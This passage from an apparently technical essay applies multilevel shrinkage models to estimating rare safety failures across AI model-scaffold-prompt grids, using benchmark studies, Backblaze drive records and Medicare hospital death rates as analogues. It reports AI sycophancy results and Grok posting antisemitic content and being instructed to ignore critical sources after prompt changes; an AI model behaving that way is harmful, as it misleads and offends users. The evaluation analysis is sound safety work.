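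A provider can't follow that advice literally for a grid of thousands of cells. It could still test every pairing of model and scaffold (24 cells in Gringras's design) and rely on pooling for finer distinctions. This would have caught the sycophancy reversals but would miss an interaction that appears only with a particular prompt or tool.

### Differences that come from format and scoring

Some of the measured spread comes from the tests rather than the models. Three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually drops the answer options when it writes the sub-questions. Only the final step includes the full question. Gringras therefore tested a version that included the options in every sub-question, using 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. Restoring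 them recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4.

This doesn't explain the sycophancy results, because the test didn't include those questions. A separate experiment suggests that missing options would have helped Opus. On 70 sycophancy items, Opus gave non-sycophantic answers 42.1% of the time when it saw the options and 75.0% when it answered in its own words. If map-reduce had only made the questions open-ended, Opus should have improved. The comparison is imperfect because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open-ended ones, but it makes it less likely that the change in format alone explains the results.

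Another possible cause is that Opus often copied the user's views into its sub-questions. It did so for 50.4% of the items, and only 18.7% of its final answers to those items were non-sycophantic, compared with 46.0% for the rest. This association may have another cause, such as some questions being more political. Llama 4 copied the views about half as often. A surrogate model could use copying as a feature, but an evaluator can only measure it by running the configuration, so it can't help with an untested cell.

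Unreadable answers also account for part of the spread. Gringras counted them as unsafe, and Opus produced more of them with map-reduce. Excluding them reduces Opus's map-reduce loss across all the multiple-choice questions from 14.7 to 10.7 points, and changes Gemini's result with ReAct from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.6. Whether to count them depends on the purpose, because an unreadable answer is a problem for a customer but is not evidence of bias.

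An AI judge can make measured failure rates differ even when the answers are identical. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers using 12 versions of the grading instructions that all defined harm the same way. Depending on the version, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. An analyst who mistook these 12 gradings for 12 configurations would estimate a prior sample size of only about 24, although the true spread is zero.

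If different teams grade different parts of a grid, their disagreements can look like differences between cells, and the model will pool too little. Using one judge for every cell removes that problem but not all bias between cells. In Zhang's data, some instructions that raised DeepSeek's harmful rate lowered MiniMax M2's. A second judge should grade a sample from every part of the grid as a check.

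### Predicting a whole language

Pooling did better in a grid of models and languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 combinations of AI model and sampling settings with 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. Its statistical model gives each combination a general safety level and each request a difficulty level, then adds adjustments for language.

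When the team hid all the results for one language, the model could still predict which answers would be unsafe, scoring 0.875 compared with 0.940 in the ordinary test. The score is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random unsafe answer than to a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. A high score shows that the predictions are in roughly the right order, but the predicted failure rates could still be wrong, because doubling them all would leave the score unchanged.

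The average trend also failed to hold for a large minority of combinations. Researchers expected models to be less safe in languages with little training text, such as Swahili, but 22 of the 61 combinations were less safe in English, including all 16 from xAI's Grok family and all four from DeepSeek. Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. An analyst knows each model's family before testing, so the statistical model can include a term for it.

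### Agents on an incomplete grid

Gringras had results for nearly every combination of model, scaffold and benchmark, but most real grids have large gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 benchmarks for AI agents from two collections. The larger collection, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, contains 29,923 task attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. These attempts include only 287 of the 6,318 conceivable combinations, or less than 5%. Many of the others would make little sense, since most scaffolds were each built for a single benchmark.

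For each benchmark, the team fitted a logistic multilevel model with crossed random effects:

log-odds of success = baseline + task + model + scaffold + task × model + task × scaffold + model × scaffold

From the variances of these terms, the team calculated how reliably a benchmark ranks AI models:

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task×model/t + V_model×scaffold/s + 3.29/(ts))

Here t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds. The constant 3.29 is the variance that a logistic model assigns to a single pass/fail result. If a model has an advantage only in certain scaffolds, the formula treats that advantage as error. The team used a second formula to rank complete systems, meaning particular pairings of model and scaffold. This formula counts such advantages as part of what the benchmark is meant to measure.

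| Benchmark | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models alone | For models alone, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

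Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for systems and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models alone. An evaluator who has tested a system on one of these benchmarks can therefore expect it to keep its rank on similar tasks. A model's results in other scaffolds are a much less reliable guide to how it will rank in a new one.

Adding tasks doesn't solve this. As t grows, the two terms divided by t disappear, and the formula becomes

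reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_model×scaffold/s)

Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the remaining error stays large. An unlimited number of tasks would add 0.097 for τ-bench Airline, the largest gain among the nine benchmarks, and 0.005 for Online-Mind2Web.

Taken at face value, the ceiling of 0.153 for Online-Mind2Web implies that the model-by-scaffold variance is about 11 times the variance between models, and that reaching a reliability of even 0.5 would take about 11 scaffolds. These estimates are very uncertain because they come from only two scaffolds. A related measure, the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models, was 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

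### How large the spreads are

The team also fitted all nine benchmarks together, which gives rough estimates of the spreads needed to predict an untested cell. The interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 0.36 in log-odds, and a further interaction specific to each benchmark had one of 0.55. The combined standard deviation for an untested pairing of a known model and a known scaffold is √(0.36² + 0.55²) = 0.66, slightly more than the 0.5 assumed for interactions in the earlier example.

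For a completely new scaffold, the calculation also includes the differences between scaffolds, which have standard deviations of 0.79 overall and 0.69 within a benchmark. This raises the combined standard deviation to 1.24. If the same spreads applied to a failure with a typical rate of 0.2%, the 95% upper limit would be about 0.6% for the untested pairing and 1.5% for the new scaffold. But these spreads describe success on agent tasks, and nobody has shown that rare safety failures vary by the same amount. DeepSeek's jump from 2.7% to 28.9% is about 2.7 in log-odds, which would be four standard deviations for an untested pairing.

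Combining benchmarks improved the estimates for models. With the same total number of tasks, projected reliability rises from about 0.44 for one benchmark to 0.75 for all nine. The pooled estimates also agreed more closely with four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did. The average agreement was 0.79 for the pooled estimates and 0.46 for simple averages, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Three of the four comparisons included only six or seven models, so the better agreement could be partly luck.

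### When the grid falls into separate pieces

Test data can inform a multilevel model's estimate for an empty cell only if the tests connect that cell to the rest of the grid. Suppose testers run model A only in scaffold 1, where it fails 1% of the time, and model B only in scaffold 2, where it fails 4% of the time. The difference could come from the model, the scaffold, or both, and no number of additional runs in these two cells could separate the two effects.

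The software will still produce estimates for the two empty cells. They depend on how much the prior allows models and scaffolds to vary.

| Prior assumption | Model A in scaffold 2 | Model B in scaffold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and scaffolds vary equally | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Models vary twice as much as scaffolds | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Scaffolds vary twice as much as models | 3.0% | 1.3% |

The test results are the same in all three rows, so the prior alone determines how much of the difference is attributed to the model and how much to the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues likewise say of their own method that priors stabilise weak estimates but don't create evidence for comparisons between disconnected parts of a grid.

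Thoroughly testing model A in scaffold 2 would connect the two halves. In the leaderboard data, nine models appear on all nine benchmarks, and one scaffold appears on eight of the benchmarks. The ninth, Online-Mind2Web, shares a scaffold only with AssistantBench. Without AssistantBench, Online-Mind2Web's scaffolds would not connect to any others. Before fitting a statistical model, a provider can check for such gaps by drawing a line between each pair of parts tested together and looking for groups that no line connects.

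Individual cells can be hard to predict even in a connected grid. In the leaderboard data, about a third of task-model pairs have only one attempt. When the team checked how well the statistical model could predict each attempt from all the others, the calculation was unstable for 21 attempts, 19 of which came from these pairs. Removing a pair's only attempt leaves no data from that pair to estimate its interaction, so the estimate relies on the population distribution.

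### A prompt change that went wrong

In July 2025, after a change to its deployed configuration, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories in replies to users on the social network X. xAI said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, that an update on July 7 had accidentally added outdated instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that it caused Grok to draw on existing posts even when they contained extremist views. xAI also said, in a passage quoted by Wccftech, that the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

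If that account is right, the model stayed the same while its configuration became much worse. Suppose xAI had pooled the results of Grok's earlier configurations and found that their failure rates followed a Beta(1, 499) distribution, so that the 95% upper limit for a new configuration was 0.6%. If the outdated instructions raised the true rate to 10%, the probability of a rate that high under the fitted distribution would have been about 10⁻²³.

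The result could have been even more misleading if nobody had recorded the update as a new configuration. The upper limit would then have been about 0.05%, based on 5,000 clean runs with a prompt that was no longer in use. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing the full text the model receives in deployment with the text used in the tests, and starting a new cell whenever they differ. This would happen often; Willison (2025) describes xAI changing Grok's prompts again within days to fix other problems.

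A better model would have used the history of prompt changes as well as failure rates. According to Fortune (2025), users found in February 2025 that someone at xAI had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, xAI blamed another unauthorised change for replies about "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. If those were two bad changes out of 40, and the analyst started with a flat prior, the chance of the next change going badly wrong would be 3/42, or about 7%. That would justify testing every change before release, but it wouldn't show that the July update was bad.

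A short test might have revealed Grok's failures. At a failure rate of 10%, 50 runs have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one failure and would produce five on average. The pooled estimate after five failures would still be only 1.1%, so the team would need to look at the raw count. The test would also need the right inputs. If Grok failed mainly when it read extremist posts, it could have passed a test of 50 ordinary questions.

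## Field records of rare failures: disk drives

Researchers need a long record of what happened afterwards to check a pooled estimate of a rare failure. The storage company Backblaze has published such a record for its drives since 2013, with one row per drive per day. Backblaze (2026) counted 344,196 drives in 2025 and reported a failure rate of 1.36%.

Amer and Long (2026) tested several statistical models on these records in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*. Their data cover 504,624 drives of 99 drive models, with 31,881 failures over about two million drive-years (one drive-year is one drive running for a year). A drive model is a product, such as Seagate's ST3000DM001. Drive models correspond to cells in the AI grid, and drive-years correspond to test runs. Backblaze records a failure when it removes a drive because it has stopped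 working or seems likely to fail soon, so the failure rate depends partly on company policy, much as an AI failure rate depends on the grader.

For each year from 2017 to 2025, Amer and Long fitted their models to the data up to December and forecast the next year's failures, with the last test period covering only the first half of 2026. They gave the models the actual drive-years for each test period, so the models had to predict failure rates but not how many drives Backblaze would buy. They also used these nine periods to develop the models, which makes the test somewhat easier than a true forecast.

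In *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020), Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker had already checked a hierarchical model against later Backblaze records, but they included only drive models with at least three failures. Amer and Long also made forecasts for drive models with few failures or no history.

### The gamma-Poisson model

The simplest pooled model in the study uses one curve of failure risk by age for all drives, with a multiplier for each drive model that raises or lowers the whole curve. A multiplier of 2 means twice the failure rate of the reference drive, an 8-terabyte Seagate introduced in 2018.

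Before a drive model has any failures, its attributes determine a prior mean, μ. These are its manufacturer, its capacity, the year it first appeared and whether it is filled with helium. Doubling the capacity, for example, multiplies μ by 0.37, and a drive from HGST has a fifth of the μ of a similar Seagate. True multipliers vary around μ according to a gamma distribution. After D failures, the estimate is

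multiplier = (α + D) / (α/μ + M)

where M is the number of failures that the same drives would have had with a multiplier of 1, given their ages and running time. This is the drug-safety shrinker's formula with a different prior mean for each cell.

The fitted value of α is 1.32, so the prior has about as much weight as 1.3 failures. If μ is 1 and a drive model has two failures where one was expected, its estimate is 3.32/2.32, or 1.43. With 200 failures where 100 were expected, the estimate is 1.99.

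Beta(1, 499), the population distribution in the earlier AI examples, carries the weight of one imaginary failure, so the two priors are about equally strong. But the AI data contain far fewer failures. A grid cell with 50 runs has an expected 0.1 failures, while the larger drive models have hundreds or thousands.

Amer and Long compared forecasts by a log score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual failure counts. Adding multipliers and attributes to a common age curve improved the score in eight of the nine test periods. Forecasts that treated all drive models alike predicted 28% to 36% too many failures overall. These results are good evidence against complete pooling but weaker evidence for shrinkage, because most of the failures came from drive models with so many failures that separate estimates would have been nearly the same as shrunken ones.

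### Drive models with no history

For a new drive model, D and M are both zero, so the estimate is μ. Over the nine test periods, 47 drive models entered service. The pooled model forecast 769 failures for them in their first periods, but 126 occurred.

Two large Seagate models introduced in 2020 account for most of the error. The forecast for them was 587 failures, but they had only 43. Without them, the forecast would have been 182 failures, still more than twice the actual 83.

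The fleet's average failure rate in the previous year was a much better single-number forecast for new drive models than μ. That average mostly reflects the drive models that Backblaze bought in large numbers, whereas a rarely used drive model can count almost as much as a common one toward μ. In a later version of the statistical model, the multipliers averaged only 76% of their prior means when weighted by use. The records do not show whether Backblaze bought some drive models in large numbers because they were doing well.

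The pooled model's predictive distribution nevertheless scored better on new drive models than any single-number forecast. With α at 1.32, a new drive model's true multiplier has a 95% chance of being between about 0.05 and 3.3 times μ. Suppose the forecast for one new drive model is 587 failures. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the probability of 43 failures is about 10⁻¹⁸⁹, because the distribution treats the failure rate as known. Under the gamma-Poisson distribution, it is about one in 900.

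The 95% ranges for the 47 new drive models contained the actual failure count 94% of the time. This is encouraging for untested cells, but most of these models had little running time in their first period, and a range that includes zero easily covers a very small count.

A more flexible statistical model, which let each drive model have its own pattern of wear as well as its own failure level, did far worse when a drive model had a short history. Toshiba's MG07ACA14TA had eight recorded failures by the end of 2018. The flexible model extrapolated from them to a forecast of about 4.5 million failures in 2019, but only nine occurred. Eight failures are enough to estimate a failure rate roughly, but they are of very little use for estimating how that rate will change with age.

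### How quickly an outlier becomes visible

The ST3000DM001 is the best-known bad drive in the Backblaze records. Its prior multiplier, based on its attributes, was 2.86. After 1,708 failures among 4,707 drives, the estimate rose to 6.87, with a 95% interval from 6.55 to 7.20.

The formula shows what the estimate would have been with fewer failures at the same rate. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the failure rates of drive models with the same attributes differ by only about 10%, which gives the prior as much weight as 100 observed failures.

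| Failures so far | Weight on the drive model's own data | Estimate with the fitted spread | Estimate with a 10% spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 24% | 3.82 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 61% | 5.32 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 76% | 5.91 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 97% | 6.76 | 4.04 |
| 1,708 | 99.8% | 6.87 | 6.38 |

Five failures, about the number expected from 14 of these drives, move the estimate more than halfway to its final value. They have this much effect because failure rates differ widely between drive models. Among models with at least 500 drive-years, the largest multiplier is about 95 times the smallest. Even among drive models with the same attributes, failure rates have a typical spread of 87% of their mean, so it takes little evidence to raise the statistical model's estimate. If the spread were 10%, five failures would hardly change it.

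The ST3000DM001 was also only a mild outlier relative to its prior, with a final multiplier 2.4 times its prior mean, μ. If its attributes had given it a prior mean of 0.2, as they do for some HGST drives, five failures at the same rate would have raised the estimate only to 0.86, an eighth of the true value. None of the 22 drive models with the most failures had a final multiplier more than about two and a half times its prior mean. The 5% cell in the earlier AI example was 25 times its population's mean, so these drives are not a severe test of whether shrinkage hides a bad cell.

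Merging two labels before the fitting may have hidden an outlier. Backblaze's files list the drive WUH721816ALE6L4 both with and without the prefix "WDC", and Amer and Long combined the two. The 26,685 drives with the prefix failed at 0.53% a year, while the 624 without it failed at 4.66%. The combined rate is 0.56%, which almost completely hides the smaller group. These rates are not adjusted for age or date, so the real difference may be smaller. But if the smaller group were a separate cell with the same mix of ages, the formula would give it a multiplier of about 0.9, compared with 0.14 for the merged drives. An AI evaluator who merges two versions of an operator prompt could hide an outlier in the same way.

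### A rate that changed

The ST3000DM001's multiplier of 6.87 is an average over periods with very different failure rates. Drives between one and two years old had 6 failures per 100 drive-years in the second quarter of 2013, 61 in the third quarter of 2014 and 28 in early 2015. Age alone can't explain a tenfold change within one age group. The files contain no batch numbers or software versions that might identify the cause.

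On the fitted age curve, the failures in the second quarter of 2013 correspond to a multiplier of about 2, lower than the drive's attributes suggested. About 60 drives failed in that quarter alone, enough for the formula to give the drive model's own data 98% of the weight. By the summer of 2014, the rate for drives between one and two years old corresponded to a multiplier of about 15. Weak shrinkage gave no protection against this increase, because the early data correctly measured a rate that later changed.

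### Good and bad years

Changes like this also made the forecast ranges too narrow. Amer and Long examined 169 combinations of drive model and year in which the drive model already had at least 20 recorded failures. Without allowance for changes between years, the 95% ranges contained only 44% of the actual counts. A quarter of the counts were below the range and 30% above it.

The ranges worked better for known drive models with fewer than 20 past failures, where they contained 95% of the counts. Those ranges were wide because the failure rates were uncertain. With more data, the estimates of past rates became more precise and the ranges narrower, but the statistical model failed to allow for changes in a drive model's rate from one year to the next.

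Amer and Long therefore added two kinds of shared change. One raises or lowers the failure rate of the whole fleet each year. The other is a shock, a random multiplier with a mean of 1 that affects all drives of one drive model in one year. If a drive model has m expected failures, the variance of its yearly count becomes

variance = m + m²/κ

where a smaller κ means larger shocks. The first term is ordinary chance, which matters less in relative terms as the number of drives grows. The second doesn't average out across drives, because they all have the same shock. The table shows the typical variation as a percentage of the expected count, using the fitted shocks.

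| Expected failures in the year | Chance alone | Chance and shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 139% |
| 10 | 32% | 70% |
| 100 | 10% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 27% |

For a drive model with 100 expected failures, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 80 to 120, and the shock widens it to about 35 to 200.

With both kinds of change, the 95% ranges for the same 169 combinations contained 92% of the counts. The ranges were also much wider, with a median width of 2.24 times the expected count instead of 0.58. For the fleet's total failures in 2023, the model without shared changes gave a range of 2,765 to 3,076, and the model with them gave 1,714 to 6,842. Only the wider range contained the actual total of 4,192.

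The shocks make the ranges reflect the uncertainty better but can't predict which years will be bad. Both models forecast about twice as many failures for 2020 as occurred.

### What carries over to AI configurations

The results for new drive models suggest an easy check for AI providers. Before testing a new configuration, an evaluator could record two forecasts of its failure rate, one from a multilevel or surrogate model and one from the recent average of all configurations. After a few dozen launches, the evaluator would know whether forecasts based on configurations' features are more accurate than the average. Until then, the upper end of the predictive range is a safer basis for a decision than the central estimate.

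Shared changes probably matter at least as much for AI. A new version of the underlying model, or a new method of getting around refusals that spreads among users, can affect every cell in the grid at once. To measure this variation, an evaluator needs to repeat the same tests in the same cells on many dates, because more runs on the same day can't capture it. Even then, the estimates may be rough. Amer and Long had thirteen yearly steps, which were too few to determine whether the fleet's failure rate had a lasting downward trend.

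Backblaze has far more failures to analyze than an AI evaluator is likely to have. Its records average 322 failures per drive model, whereas the earlier example of 16,000 AI test runs produced 32 failures across 320 cells, an average of 0.1 per cell. The drive failures are concentrated in 46 models, and the other 53 had only 211 between them. To average ten failures per cell at a rate of 0.2%, an evaluator would need 16 million runs across the 3,200-cell grid. Disk failures are also easier to notice, because Backblaze monitors each drive every day, while a harmful AI response may go unrecorded unless someone grades it.

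AI configurations also have no close equivalent to physical wear. A drive's fitted failure risk falls during its first months and then rises with age, so an old drive's record helps predict how a younger one will age. There is no reason to expect an AI configuration's failure rate to follow the same curve. A configuration can also be run thousands of times in a day, whereas a drive takes a year to provide one drive-year of data.

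## An audited public system: hospital death rates

Many hospitals treat so few heart attack patients that later deaths can't confirm or refute an estimate of any one hospital's death rate. Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over, still publishes pooled estimates for these hospitals. Outside researchers audited the estimates by checking small hospitals as a group.

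### How Medicare calculates a hospital's rate

Medicare's website Hospital Compare published the share of each hospital's heart attack patients who died within 30 days of admission. The national figure was about 15%. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (George, Ročková and colleagues, 2017) analysed records covering between 1 and 2,782 of these patients per hospital, with a median of 79.

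The statistical model behind the website is a logistic multilevel model:

log-odds of death = hospital effect + patient's risk factors

hospital effect ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The risk factors include age, diabetes and earlier heart attacks. The hospital effects all come from one normal distribution, so the model treats hospitals as exchangeable once it has adjusted for their patients. Medicare then publishes

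published rate = (predicted deaths / expected deaths) × national death rate

Both death counts are for the hospital's own patients. Expected deaths are the number the model predicts if an average hospital had treated them. Predicted deaths are the number it predicts using the hospital's own effect, after shrinkage.

Suppose four of a hospital's ten patients died, when an average hospital would have lost two. The unshrunk ratio is 4/2, which would give a published rate of 30%. If shrinkage removes nine-tenths of the excess, the predicted number is 2.2 deaths and the published rate is 16.5%. A hospital with almost no patients gets a rate close to 15% however many of them die.

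Shrinkage can be substantial even for larger hospitals. Among 68 Swedish hospitals, each with at least 107 heart attack patients, raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%. Estimates from a multilevel model ranged only from 6.3% to 12.2%, according to *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)*.

### Checking small hospitals as a group

Three patients are too few to check a hospital's estimated death rate of 15%, but several hundred hospitals of that size together have enough patients to measure their average death rate. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) tested Medicare's model this way, using data on 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals. They compared the average death rate that the model gave for small hospitals with those hospitals' actual death rate. The model's figure was significantly too low, and its predictions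 improved when the team added each hospital's volume, meaning its number of heart attack patients.

George and colleagues, a team that included Silber and Rosenbaum, repeated the test on held-out data. They had records of 377,615 patients at 4,289 hospitals, fitted the models to the first two years and kept the last six months for checking. The smallest fifth of hospitals had each treated at most 23 Medicare heart attack patients in three years. In the last six months, these 747 hospitals had 1,302 patients, an average of fewer than two each.

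Their patients were older and sicker than those at large hospitals, with an average age of 84 compared with 78. The team therefore matched each patient with five similar ones from the largest fifth of hospitals. The table compares the actual death rates with the predictions of Medicare's model and two alternatives.

| Patients | Died within 30 days | Medicare's model | Model with volume | Model with volume, staffing and procedures |
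|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,302 at the smallest hospitals | 28.3% | 23.1% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| 6,510 similar patients at the largest hospitals | 19.8% | 21.6% | 20.7% | 21.0% |
| All 50,278 at the largest hospitals | 12.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% |

Medicare's model predicted 301 deaths at the smallest hospitals, but 369 patients died. The death rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted, whereas chance would typically have moved it by about 1.2 points if the model had been right. The model also predicted a 1.5-point gap in death rates between similar patients at small and large hospitals, but the actual gap was 8.5 points.

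The simpler alternative changes only the mean of the hospital effects, letting it depend on volume, so a small hospital's estimate moves towards the average for small hospitals instead of the national average. The value an estimate moves towards is called its shrinkage target. In the fitted model, the odds of death for similar patients are about 37% lower at a hospital with 500 patients than at one with five.

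The fuller model adds the numbers of nurses and trainee doctors per bed, whether the hospital can perform procedures such as inserting a stent, and an interaction between volume and the patient's age. It had the best overall score on the held-out patients, but the simpler volume model came closer to the actual death rate at the smallest hospitals, by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

George and colleagues also found a problem in the published ratio. Small hospitals tend to have higher death rates, and they are numerous but treat few patients, so the average hospital is worse than the hospital that treats the average patient. Expected deaths based on the average hospital are therefore too high, which makes the published rates too low. They recommend calculating each hospital's death rate as if it had treated every patient in the data. An AI evaluator can measure the equivalent failure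 rate directly by running the same requests in every cell.

### The same pattern in heart surgery

A different team, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020), found the same error using data on heart valve replacement surgery. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* used data on 115,084 patients at 1,166 hospitals to compare Medicare's standard method with one that uses hospital volume to set the shrinkage target.

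An actual ratio of 1.90 in the table means patients died 1.9 times as often as their risk factors predicted. The last column shows how often a hospital's star rating, from one to five, changed when the team used the volume-based target.

| Patients per hospital | Actual ratio for the whole group | Median ratio from the standard method | Hospitals whose star rating changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 | 29.1% |
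| 25–49 | 1.37 | 0.98 | 8.5% |
| 50–124 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 10.4% |

The standard method made the smallest hospitals look almost exactly average, although their patients died nearly twice as often as expected. With volume-based targets, the median ratios did not differ significantly from the actual ones. Of the 93 smallest hospitals with three stars under the standard method, 43 dropped to two stars and 13 to one.

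Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method doesn't distort star ratings for hospitals with at least 25 cases, Medicare's cutoff for public reporting. The smallest hospitals in the heart attack audit would fall below that cutoff. But this conclusion doesn't extend to the underlying death rates. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases mostly kept their stars, yet the standard method put their median ratio at 0.98 when the group's actual ratio was 1.37.

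The cutoff also leaves patients without information about the group with the worst results, about a quarter of the hospitals in the study. A cutoff of 25 runs would make little sense for an AI grid. At a death rate of 15%, 25 patients produce 3.75 expected deaths, but at a failure rate of 0.2%, a cell needs 1,875 runs to produce as many expected failures.

### When the amount of data predicts the risk

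The audits found more than ordinary shrinkage error. As in the beta-binomial model, a hospital's own results get only a small weight, w, if it has few patients. If small hospitals have a higher true average than the target, the average error for the group is roughly

(1 − w) × (target − group's true average)

If w is 10% and the group's true average is five points above the target, the estimates will be 4.5 points too low on average. Combining hundreds of hospitals cancels out the luck in their individual results, but this error remains because it is in the same direction for all of them.

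Analysts know how many patients a hospital has before they count its deaths. If that number predicts risk, the hospitals are not exchangeable, and the model pulls the estimates for small hospitals most strongly towards a shared target that is wrong for them. Shrinkage then misjudges small hospitals as a class, whereas in the tyranny of the majority described earlier it penalised unusual individuals.

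The relationship between volume and risk was unsurprising. *Hospital volume and 30-day mortality for three common medical conditions* (Ross, Normand and colleagues, 2010) found that death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia fell as hospital volume rose. The heart attack data alone covered 734,972 admissions at 4,128 hospitals. Harlan Krumholz, whose team had proposed Medicare's model in 2006, was a coauthor. More recently, *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combined 17 studies of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found 10% lower odds of death at high-volume hospitals, although results varied widely between studies.

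But the relationship doesn't hold for every condition. *Do small hospitals have lower quality*, a study of English hospitals, found that heart attack death rates were 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400. It found no significant relationship with size for strokes or hip fractures, and deaths after emergency admissions were slightly more common in the largest hospitals. An analyst therefore has to measure the relationship separately for each outcome.

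### The case for Medicare's method

Without shrinkage, small hospitals would receive very unfair ratings. If a hospital treats ten patients, each with a 15% risk of death, there is a 5% chance that at least four will die and a 20% chance that none will. Judged by its raw death rate, the hospital would appear disastrous in the first case and perfect in the second.

Medicare asked a committee of statisticians to review its method after complaints that it masked the performance of small hospitals. Its report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), defended shrinkage with the example of a hospital that has two heart attack patients. The hospital's raw death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but its true rate almost certainly lies between 5% and 25%. Shrinkage also stops a small hospital's rating from swinging from year to year. The committee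 did not settle whether the shrinkage target should depend on a hospital's patient volume, and gave several reasons for caution.

One objection is that a volume-based target would be unfair to good small hospitals, because it would pull their estimates towards the results of worse ones. George and colleagues accept this objection, and their results show how serious it could be. Medicare's model classified all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest-volume quarter as having average mortality, while the fuller model classified 906 of them as having high mortality. For a hospital with very few patients, that label must come mostly from its size, staffing and facilities. The team recommends publishing the uncertainty beside each estimate and looking for other features that distinguish good small hospitals from bad ones.

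A hospital's volume can be a result of its quality as well as a cause. Staff may improve with practice, but a hospital with poor results may also lose patients. Ash and colleagues therefore preferred features such as the number of beds, though they thought that volume from earlier years would probably cause no problem. George and colleagues found that death rates were also strongly related to the number of beds in 2008, before their study period began. For prediction, the direction of causation matters less than whether the relationship will continue.

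The hardest objection to answer is that small hospitals may treat patients who are sicker in ways that billing records don't show, which matching can't correct for. The group audit would still correctly show that the model predicted too few deaths, but the hospitals might not be to blame for the difference.

The committee understood Medicare's legal task as comparing each hospital with a national standard. Ash and colleagues say a hospital's size should never affect its expected deaths, because that would hold small hospitals to a different standard. They argue that size can still help estimate predicted deaths, the numerator of the ratio, so volume-based targets need not conflict with Medicare's task. They called studying targets based on hospital features a top priority, but neither endorsed nor rejected volume as one of those features.

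The committee distinguished this comparison from a patient's question about which hospital to choose, which it had not been asked to address. A good answer to that question should use everything that predicts survival, including the hospital's features. Yet the developers of the heart attack measure say it is meant partly to inform consumers, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 0230*. A customer choosing an AI configuration is in the patient's position and should want an estimate that uses every useful predictor.

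### What Medicare does now

Medicare has kept the measure despite the audits. In 2021, a review committee of the National Quality Forum, which evaluates measures of health care quality, voted 17 to 0 to support endorsing the measure (National Quality Forum, *CSAC Memo*, 2021). A year earlier, Glance and colleagues had said they knew of no developer that had submitted a measure with volume-based shrinkage targets to the Forum.

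Medicare updated the measure again in August 2026. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that the measure will include patients in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that Medicare funds, and cover two years of data; the earlier version used three. It describes no change to the shrinkage target. Adding patients will reduce shrinkage and shortening the period will increase it, so the net effect will differ between hospitals. The revised death rates will affect hospital payments from the 2032 programme year, according to ECG Management Consultants' *CMS Issues FY 2027 Hospital IPPS and LTCH PPS Final Rule*.

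### Why thinly tested AI configurations could be worse

The number of test runs in a cell of an AI grid could also be related to that cell's risk. If testers choose cells in proportion to customer use, they will rarely test unusual combinations of prompts and tools. Developers may also have fixed many failures in the popular cells because users reported them, and safety training may include few examples that resemble the unusual combinations. Customers might abandon a configuration that fails often, as patients avoid a bad hospital.

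If testers instead concentrate on cells that look dangerous, the thinly tested cells will be safer than average and the pooled model will overestimate their failure rates. An evaluator should record why a cell has few runs, because a cell that nobody uses may need a different shrinkage target from one that testers considered safe.

An evaluator could add customer use to the multilevel model, as George and colleagues did with hospital volume, and estimate from the data the direction and size of its relationship to the failure rate. Customer use measured before testing is a better predictor than the number of test runs if testers add runs after seeing a failure. The evaluator would still need to check the estimates for cells with no runs, because the model can only extend a trend learned from tested cells.

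### Copying the audit

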